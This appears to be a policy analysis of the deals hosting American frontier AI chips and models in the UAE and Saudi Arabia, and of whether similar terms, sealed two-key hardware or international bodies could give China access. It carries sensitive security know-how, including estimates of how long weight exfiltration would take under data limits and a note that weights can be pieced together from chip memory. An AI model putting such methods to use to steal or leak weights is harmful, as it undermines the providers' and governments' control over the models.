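The main Emirati company involved is G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. G42 had old ties to China, and officials in Washington feared China could use the Middle East to get chips it was not allowed to buy. From October 2023, American exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to parts of the region, ThePrint reported. Late that year, G42 announced it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and selling its Chinese investments, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*.

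Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and checks on customers. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies. Microsoft (2024) described it as binding and said the US and UAE governments had helped to shape it.

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At full size, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). One gigawatt would be Stargate UAE, a cluster that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate, with chips from Nvidia (SoftBank Group, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presented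 the project as a way to help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, aims for 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, according to the Middle East Institute.

Approval of the chips took much longer than the announcements suggested. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the Commerce Department waited until November 2025 to approve 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors for G42 and Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years.

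| Project | Power in late 2026 | Chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Buildings for the first 200 megawatts finished, testing under way | A first batch had reached G42 by May 2026, number unpublished | OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Running, capacity unpublished | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s by November 2025, with licences for 60,400 more | Public bodies, companies and consumers |
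| Humain | Running capacity unpublished | Some Blackwell chips since December 2025 | Some Saudi government services, reportedly |

Stargate UAE is close to opening. G42's data-centre company finished the first two buildings in December 2026, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus*. They are now entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The two buildings make up 4 per cent of the planned campus. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* had promised 500 megawatts in 2026.

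### Chips, service and weights

The deals can involve three kinds of sharing. A country that hosts chips gets computing power, which its companies can use to train their own models. It can also use an American model through an API. Or the provider can run the model in the country, which puts a copy of the weights there, at least in the chips' memory.

The Gulf deals clearly allow the first two and seem to allow the third, although nobody has published terms for it. Microsoft (2025) says it uses its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it must load their weights there. It does not name the models, so they could be older or smaller than the companies' best. Stargate UAE's partners promise fast responses from local computers, which would also require weights on the site.

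American export rules now place few limits on where a company may keep its weights. A rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of closed models' weights and set security requirements for approved foreign data centres, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Commerce Department never enforced it. In November 2026 the department formally removed most of the rule, including the export category for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department can still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did with Fable 5. Otherwise, the company that owns the weights largely decides whether to send them to Abu Dhabi.

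That company can protect the weights by keeping them encrypted, employing its own guards and staff, and limiting how much data may leave the building. Suppose a data centre sends out 10 billion tokens of answers a day, as in the earlier example of a million officials. At about four bytes a token, that is 40 gigabytes. If the company blocks anything above that amount, a hacker would need at least 75 days to send out a three-terabyte model, and users would get no answers during that time.

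A limit of this kind is useful against a hacker in another country but not against the host, who could carry a storage drive out of the building. To guard against the host, the provider has to rely on confidential computing and on keys kept elsewhere. Microsoft says its 2025 licences required "stringent technology safeguards" without describing them. No public evidence shows whether these would stop a determined government that controlled the site.

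### The published terms and the gaps

In July 2026, the US Commerce Department eased export controls for the UAE, adding it to a group of countries that get the most favourable treatment, most of them close allies. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), published by the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the country's military partnership with the United States as the reason, including the UAE's support in the war with Iran.

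Just Security described the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42, which is roughly right, but other Emirati companies still need a licence for advanced chips. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), exempts only Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle are among the eight. State-owned companies not named in the rule are not exempt, nor are government contractors. The National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrected press reports that described the chips as licence-free for the whole country.

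| Term | What the Gulf deals provide | How much is known |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Microsoft ships chips to its own data centres | Unknown for Stargate UAE |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle run Stargate UAE, which G42 builds | Published |
| Permitted users | American technology companies and approved cloud providers | Reported, without a list |
| Chinese equipment | G42 promised to move to non-Chinese technology | Promise public, compliance unknown |
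| Investment | The UAE matches its spending with investment in American AI infrastructure | Published, without a schedule |
| Reporting | Security and reporting duties on the 2025 licences | Reported, without details |
| Inspection | An American export control officer works in the UAE, and G42 is testing live monitoring | Published, but rights to enter buildings unknown |
| Suspension | G42's exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless Washington acts | Published, but other grounds unknown |

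TechRepublic's *In 'Major Milestone,' US and UAE Team Up* reported in 2025 that the US and UAE governments would jointly regulate access to the campus. A source told The National (2025) that "approved UAE entities" would get the chips they needed.

The expiry date is the most unusual term. G42 and Core42 have to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. The exemption expires about nine months after it began, without any further decision by Washington. Expiry would stop new shipments but would not bring back the chips G42 already has.

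### Diversion, enforcement and the host's leverage

A Chinese company can rent chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet instead of smuggling them out. Just Security warned that the July rule made this easier because G42 and others no longer needed the licences whose conditions had limited Chinese renters.

The Commerce Department partly closed that gap in November. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give companies with headquarters or parent companies in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million points on an official performance scale, which equals about 2,400 A100 chips, or 3 per cent of what Microsoft's licences allowed in the UAE. Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote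 Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose their favourable status.

Enforcing this depends on knowing who is renting. G42 is testing a system called the Common Operating Picture, which the UAE Embassy says tracks every task on the chips and lets American officials see in real time whether only authorised customers are using them. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, welcomed the system but called it "a voluntary framework", so G42 could presumably stop using it.

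It is unclear how completely the UAE has broken with Chinese technology. According to the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank cited by DW, the country cut all its AI ties with China in 2023. Just Security says reports of links between G42 and Huawei may explain the State Department's continuing concern. The UAE's ambassador says the country is "not hedging". But MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, has put more money into a Paris data centre for the French developer Mistral, which gives Abu Dhabi another option if Washington becomes less cooperative.

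Some critics worry more about the host's power. A Carnegie Endowment article, written just before Trump returned to office, sets out the case that a host government could steal weights from a local data centre, or seize the building if it thought a major breakthrough was near. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015, and would have found the job easier on Saudi soil. The article also cites Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956. *OpenAI, Oracle to Help UAE Develop Massive Data Center* (Hawkins, Ghaffary and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials in the first months of Trump's second term had similar doubts about moving American AI capacity abroad.

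A host can gain leverage without seizing anything. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, and would lose a great deal if the US and UAE governments fell out. The UAE also has influence in Washington. Under the July rule, the US would look favourably on chip exports involving MGX, which had used a digital currency from a Trump family company to make a $2 billion investment. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Commerce Secretary Lutnick testify about the decision. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the UAE earned better terms through good security or through money and military support.

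Supporters of the deals answer that refusal would also carry risks. According to the Carnegie article, they argue that countries often stay with their first supplier, and that Chinese companies would gladly serve those the United States turned away. While Saudi Arabia faced limits on American chips, it invested in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI.

Emirati leaders, by contrast, complained that Washington was too slow. Six months passed between the campus announcement and the November 2025 approvals. US officials reportedly held back the chips until the UAE acted on its investment pledges. By July 2026 only the first batch had reached G42. A recipient therefore cannot count on delivery once a framework is signed, and the supplier may use each shipment to seek further concessions.

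### What the Iran war did to hosted data centres

In early March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain (Soliman, 2026, *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*). Iran justified the attacks by citing American support for the industry, according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry*. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

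Stargate UAE's site is especially exposed. In April Iran's armed forces named it as a target in a video, with a map showing it beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in September that planners were replacing the single campus with smaller sites across the country. They were considering underground buildings, air defences, and mountain sites for the most sensitive military work. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. Construction has continued at the original site, where G42 has finished the first buildings and is preparing the next phase.

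Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told Egypt Independent (2026) that operators had mostly protected data centres against hackers, not missiles. The two kinds of protection can conflict. Spreading a model over ten sites means that one missile destroys less of the service, but it also gives a thief ten places to try. If each site has a 2 per cent chance of a successful theft in a year, and the chances are independent, the risk rises from 2 per cent with one site to

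1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

with ten. A provider could lower the risk by keeping frontier weights at only one or two of the sites, but the best model would then be the easiest to knock out. An attack can also weaken security at the site it hits, because guards may have to leave while storage drives survive in the rubble.

The war has made hosting less profitable too. Before it began, the UAE could connect a 100-megawatt data centre in about 22 months, slightly faster than the United States. Just Security estimated that a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs other than computers, and war insurance costing 0.5 per cent of the investment each year would probably make returns lower in the UAE than in the United States.

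In September an adviser to data-centre operators told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred, while some foreign investors preferred to wait. Soliman argued against moving AI work out of the Gulf. He had earlier recommended building there because it would help American technology spread faster than China's.

The war weakens one of the main attractions of hosting for a recipient country. Amazon's services in the UAE were still disrupted six months after the March strikes. A ministry using a model that ran in the United States would have kept its access as long as the cables worked. Hosting protects a country against some foreign interference but exposes the service to attacks on that country's territory, so the country would still want a second copy elsewhere.

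In the Gulf, the supplier and the host at least shared an enemy. If the United States and China went to war, Washington might itself want to destroy an American data centre in China to keep the chips and weights out of Chinese hands. The provider would have to plan for losing the weights, and Beijing for losing the service in the first hours of the war.

### The same terms offered to China

The UAE could accept these terms partly because it had to give up little that it badly wanted. It dropped some Chinese suppliers, and it had no frontier developers on China's scale to hold back. It made a similar choice in 2009 when it promised not to enrich uranium, and its embassy now cites that agreement as proof that it protects American technology. The deals are a useful guide to what a host can be asked for, but most of their terms would fail with China.

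Ownership of the chips would be the easiest condition to settle. China already lets some companies buy Nvidia's H200, and it could rent American-owned chips instead. Inspectors could count the machines if Beijing let them in. Remote location checks would cause more trouble, given Beijing's suspicions about the H20.

An American operator would be harder to accept. Foreign cloud companies in China work through local partners. For example, a Chinese company, 21Vianet, runs Microsoft's Azure service there. If Beijing insisted on the same arrangement, people subject to Chinese intelligence law would work next to the weights. American staff could watch them but would depend on Chinese visas and police. An American government would probably not allow frontier weights into such a building, although it might tolerate an older model.

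China has shown some willingness to accept rules about users. Since January 2026 Washington has reviewed licence applications for certain chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions require buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and cap a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of its American sales, according to the Federal Register (2026). ByteDance and Tencent have received H200s since then, so some Chinese companies seem prepared to accept such checks, at least on paper. Washington could verify the names on a list of users, but not whether the Chinese army was using an approved account.

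G42 promised to change suppliers, but Beijing would never remove Chinese equipment from its networks. It might agree to a data centre with only American equipment, which inspectors could check rack by rack. That would satisfy a narrow security rule but not the condition's wider purpose in the Gulf, which was to pull the customer away from China.

Investment would not help much either. The UAE's embassy says the country has committed to invest a total of $1.4 trillion in the United States. China could afford to invest too, but American politicians would probably see Chinese ownership of AI data centres in Texas as a threat. Investment is easy to verify, but neither side may want it. Alibaba or a Chinese ministry could not become an American company, as G42 has to.

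Live monitoring would give Washington the best evidence of who was using the chips, but it would also give Beijing the most reason to refuse. G42 can let American officials monitor its customers because the UAE relies on the United States for its defence, whereas a Chinese ministry would be revealing its work to its main adversary. The ministry might accept monitoring of only the number of chips and their total use, which would reveal a large training run but provide little evidence of whether someone was planning a cyberattack.

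A fixed term might suit both sides if it were long enough to plan around, but an exemption that lapses after nine months would only encourage China to prepare for its end. The United States could easily stop new shipments and model updates because it controls both. But it would need inspectors inside a building in China, just after relations had broken down, to confirm that nobody had kept a copy of the weights.

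## Arrangements meant to make access more acceptable

China would probably reject most of the terms that the UAE accepted, because it would then depend on a service that the US government could monitor and shut off. Several designs are meant to soften those terms without handing over the model's weights. Most are only proposals, and no provider is known to have offered one to the Chinese government.

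### Notice periods and compensation

The cheapest protection is a contract in which the provider promises to keep the service running for, say, 90 days after giving notice, and to pay if it stops sooner. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy when Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026. The paper recommends that customers get notice clauses where they can, and that governments negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and a right to buy a substitute.

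Notice is worth most when a service is slow to replace. In the earlier example, a cyber defence worth $50,000 a day took 200 days to replace, so losing it suddenly cost $10 million. With 90 days' notice, the customer can start replacing the service while it still works, and the loss falls to $5.5 million. The provider could deposit that sum with a bank in a neutral country, so the customer would not have to sue for it.

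An American company cannot keep serving a customer once the US government orders it to stop. The government would therefore have to sign the agreement too, and it would insist on an exception for emergencies. Any crisis that made Washington want to cut China off would probably count as one. China could still claim compensation, but money would not replace the AI's help in finding software flaws, and it could arrive years late, as Iran's Eurodif repayment did.

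Notice also helps a customer that wants to copy the model. Over a 90-day notice period, a million officials each using 10,000 tokens a day would receive 900 billion tokens of answers, 90 times the amount assumed in the earlier example for training a useful student model. The provider could lower the quota as soon as it gave notice, but that would amount to a partial cut-off.

### Capacity in a third country

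The provider could reserve computers for China in a country that both governments tolerate, such as Singapore or Switzerland. China would pay for a fixed number of chips for several years, and the provider could not give them to anyone else. This would help protect China's access during a chip shortage, when an American provider would be tempted to move capacity to its customers at home. Such a shortage could occur if deliveries stopped from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips.

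Reserved capacity does not protect against an American order to cut off access if an American company runs the site. To prevent a cutoff, a local operator would need the right to keep running the model after the provider withdrew. Washington would have to let a foreign company hold frontier weights, and Beijing would have to trust the host government to resist American pressure. There is good reason to doubt that a host government could do so, because SWIFT suspended Iranian banks in 2018 against European policy.

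A site like this could run without a connection to the United States. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of rules for protecting models from the most capable states, would require weights to stay in an isolated area inside a single building and limit how much data could leave. Staff would move larger files on encrypted drives, so a courier could deliver new versions of the model.

The operator might still be able to copy the model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models that run on rented machines, explains that the weights stay unchanged in the chips' memory for long periods, so someone with access to the hardware can piece the model together from repeated partial readings.

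### Sealed hardware with two keys

The provider could instead send the weights to China inside devices that neither government could run alone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a suitable device: a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip, with an extra processor that enforces agreed rules. A version with two keys could work like this:

1. The provider encrypts the weights with a secret key. Suppose the key is 1011, although a real one would be far longer.
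2. It picks a random number of the same length, such as 0110. It then writes a second number with a 1 wherever the key and the random number differ, which gives 1101. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key.
3. The United States keeps one number and China keeps the other. Each sends its number to the device in encrypted form.
4. The device combines the two numbers in the same way to recover the key, then decrypts the weights and runs the model. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the key.
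5. After an agreed period the device stops, unless both governments approve another one.

The length of that period determines how much protection China gets. If it is an hour, the United States can stop the model almost immediately. If it is 90 days, an American decision to stop it, made at a random moment, takes effect after 45 days on average. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also describes a version with no expiry, in which one state would irrevocably share a model with other states' devices and those states could use it in complete privacy.

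China would also have to believe that the devices contained no American back door. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending everything through two processors, one made by each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each side could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other.

Nobody has built such a device to the standard this would require. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists a tamper-proof "secure weight module" among the ten most important projects in AI security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protecting weights from the most capable states could take many years.

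A thief may need to break into only one device to extract a model, though the largest models are spread over dozens of chips. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if 1,000 devices were rigged, inspectors who tested one device in every thousand would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. By the same formula, if only one device were rigged, they would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it.

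Updates are also difficult because both governments would have to approve them. If Chinese engineers found a way around the model's filters, Beijing could refuse to approve the fix. The devices could reject software past a certain age, but then Washington could stop the service by refusing to approve the next version.

### A reserve supplier

The IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel, has no AI equivalent, but an independent body could run one. It would keep a copy of a frontier model and the computers to run it, and would provide access if the usual supplier stopped for political reasons. The United States would have to deposit recent weights, and China would have to let the body judge whether China's conduct still entitled it to access.

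A stored model loses value much faster than stored fuel. If the usefulness of the best model doubles every 12 months, a six-month-old copy is 71 per cent as useful as the newest one. China's own best model would be 63 per cent as useful if it trails by eight months, so the reserve would add a little. If it trails by three months, it would be 84 per cent as useful, and the reserve would add nothing. To be worth much to China, the reserve would need a new American model every few months, which Washington would be very reluctant to supply.

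A country without frontier developers would gain more from a reserve, but it can also build one itself. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing an open model's weights domestically, with enough computers to run it, and regularly practising the switch to it. They estimate that this would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The country would need the computers as well as the weights, since Moonshot advises using at least 64 AI chips to run its Kimi K3 model.

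Such a reserve would be weaker in cyber defence. In July 2026, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

### An international body that runs the service

Governments could also keep any single country from controlling the service. Ho and colleagues suggest that their Frontier AI Collaborative could buy access from developers, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for poorer countries. However, if the Collaborative only bought access from an American company, the US government could cut off every member by ordering the company to stop service.

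*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. The partnership could keep the weights in one place and give users in every member country access through a central API, or it could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which could adapt the model and sell access to it. Belfield compares these licensed operators to power stations that receive enriched uranium under inspection. Inspectors would check that the operators did not copy the weights or retrain the model to do something dangerous.

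Licensed operators would give members more independence than an API would, but each would be another place where someone could steal the weights. Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions after consulting its allies, who could leave if they disliked the results. Adversaries are involved only at the last stage, through agreements resembling arms control.

Abecassis and colleagues propose a group that excludes both the United States and China. Its members would build their own model and then decide whether to license it, run it centrally or release the weights. This would guarantee members access to the model, though they would still need American chips. It would not help a rival that wants access to an American model.

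Intelsat, an international organisation set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, is an older precedent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) sets out what its members received in return for investing money and paying for their use:

- satellite service and a return on their investment
- contracts in proportion to their investment, if their companies' bids were competitive
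- free access to all inventions and technical data
- the right to own and operate their own ground stations.

The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would not fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed 12.5 per cent on top of the American share, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If members could not agree on certain questions within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The allies accepted American dominance partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate. New terms took effect in 1973 and capped its share at 40 per cent.

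Intelsat shows that a leading country can share control with allies and still get what it wants, but it is weak evidence about rivals. American officials avoided negotiating through the United Nations partly because they feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays, and the Soviets launched their own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. European governments considered threatening to build a competitor but realised that they lacked the technology, whereas China already has competing models. China might also ask for the technical data that Intelsat's members received, which would help it build better models.

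Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and eight other founders would share 15 per cent. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. All the founders would also have access to kill switches for the data centres.

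Under Forethought's proposal, China could buy a share as an ordinary member. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Non-members could buy restricted API access if they did not launch cyberattacks on members and did not train very large models without permission.

These terms would give China little protection. Major decisions, including enforcement, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders would together hold 67 per cent of the votes, so they could overrule China even if it had bought every share on sale.

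### Mutual dependence

China might accept dependence on an American model more readily if the United States depended on China for something equally important. The United States already does to some extent, since China dominates the supply of rare earths and other raw materials. Neither side would have to build anything new, but both governments would have to stop trying to end their dependence on each other, an effort on which they are spending heavily.

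Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which each side could disable much of the other's AI hardware by refusing to renew its operating licences. They don't expect either side to use this power regularly, but it would let the side that was behind bargain for slower progress or shared technology. Congress would be very unlikely to agree to let China disable American data centres.

The threat of retaliation would discourage justified cut-offs as well as unfair ones. If a Chinese ban on mineral exports would cost the United States $5 billion, Washington might tolerate $1 billion of damage from Chinese misuse of the model rather than cut off access. Retaliation could also take longer to have an effect. A provider can close an account within minutes, but American factories may have months of minerals in stock.

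### A blockade of Taiwan

Suppose Chinese hospitals, ministries and power companies have used an American model for three years when Chinese ships begin turning back cargo vessels bound for Taiwan. The US president wants to end China's access at once, before its armed forces can use the model to plan cyberattacks.

| Design | What the US can stop within an hour | What it can stop within 90 days | What China keeps | What either side could seize or copy |
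|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract for an API | Everything, by declaring an emergency | Everything | Saved answers and a claim to compensation | The US could try to freeze the compensation |
| Local operator in a third country | New versions | Everything, if the host gives in | The current model until then | The host could seize the site, and spies could copy the weights |
| Sealed hardware, 90-day approval | New versions | Everything | The current model until approval expires | China could seize the devices and try to open them |
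| Sealed hardware, no expiry | New versions | New versions only | The current model | China could try to open the devices, with no deadline |
| Reserve supplier | The main service | The reserve, if its board or host agrees | An older model, if the board approves | The host could seize the stored copy |
| International body on Forethought's terms | Everything, with a kill switch | Everything | Saved answers and perhaps its shares | Founders could seize data centres on their own soil |
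| API with mutual dependence | Everything | Everything | Saved answers and control of its minerals | China could save answers but not take the weights |

China would choose when to start the blockade, so the average delay of 45 days for sealed hardware would not apply. It could start just after both governments had approved another 90 days, which would give its armed forces the model for nearly the whole period. American officials would know this and might refuse the next approval whenever tension rose. China could take a refusal as a sign that the United States expected a war.

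An API avoids that problem, but a shutoff would affect every user alike. Chinese hospitals would lose the service within the hour, although they had nothing to do with the blockade. The provider could exempt them, but the armed forces might then use the hospitals' accounts.

### What each protection costs

The next table scores the designs from 0 to 3. In the first three columns, 0 means the design answers China's objection no better than an ordinary API, and 3 means it largely removes the objection. In the last column, 3 means the weights are as safe as behind an API. The scores are rough judgements, and those for sealed hardware assume that it works reasonably well.

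| Design | Dependence | Surveillance | Withdrawal | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Contract for an API | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Local operator in a third country | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sealed hardware, 90-day approval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sealed hardware, no expiry | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Reserve supplier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| International body on Forethought's terms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
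| API with mutual dependence | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The designs that best protect China from having its access withdrawn are mostly those in which the United States can shut off the least within an hour. The United States could use the same switch to end the service in a political quarrel or during a cyberattack, so weakening it for one purpose weakens it for the other. Mutual dependence leaves the switch in place but makes the United States afraid to use it.

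Privacy involves a similar trade-off. A sealed device that reports nothing would keep a Chinese ministry's plans secret, but it would also hide misuse that might justify cutting off access. Moving the weights closer to China makes the service harder to withdraw, but it also makes the weights easier to steal.

An independent panel could partly separate fair cut-offs from unfair ones. The United States could suspend the service at once but would have to restore it unless the panel found evidence of misuse within, say, three days. In the earlier example, access was worth 40, and misconduct reduced its expected value by 8 because the chance of losing access was 50 per cent after misconduct and 30 per cent otherwise. Suppose the panel cut those chances to 35 and 5 per cent. More misconduct would go unpunished, but the expected loss from misconduct would rise to 40 × (0.35 − 0.05) = 12, because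 good behaviour would be more likely to keep the service running. If China could veto any cut-off, both chances would fall to zero and misconduct would not put its access at risk.

The panel would need records of what Chinese users had asked the model, so China would have to give up some privacy to get a fair hearing. Washington would probably not obey an order to restore the service during a blockade of Taiwan, so the panel would mainly protect China in smaller disputes, such as the one that shut down Fable 5.
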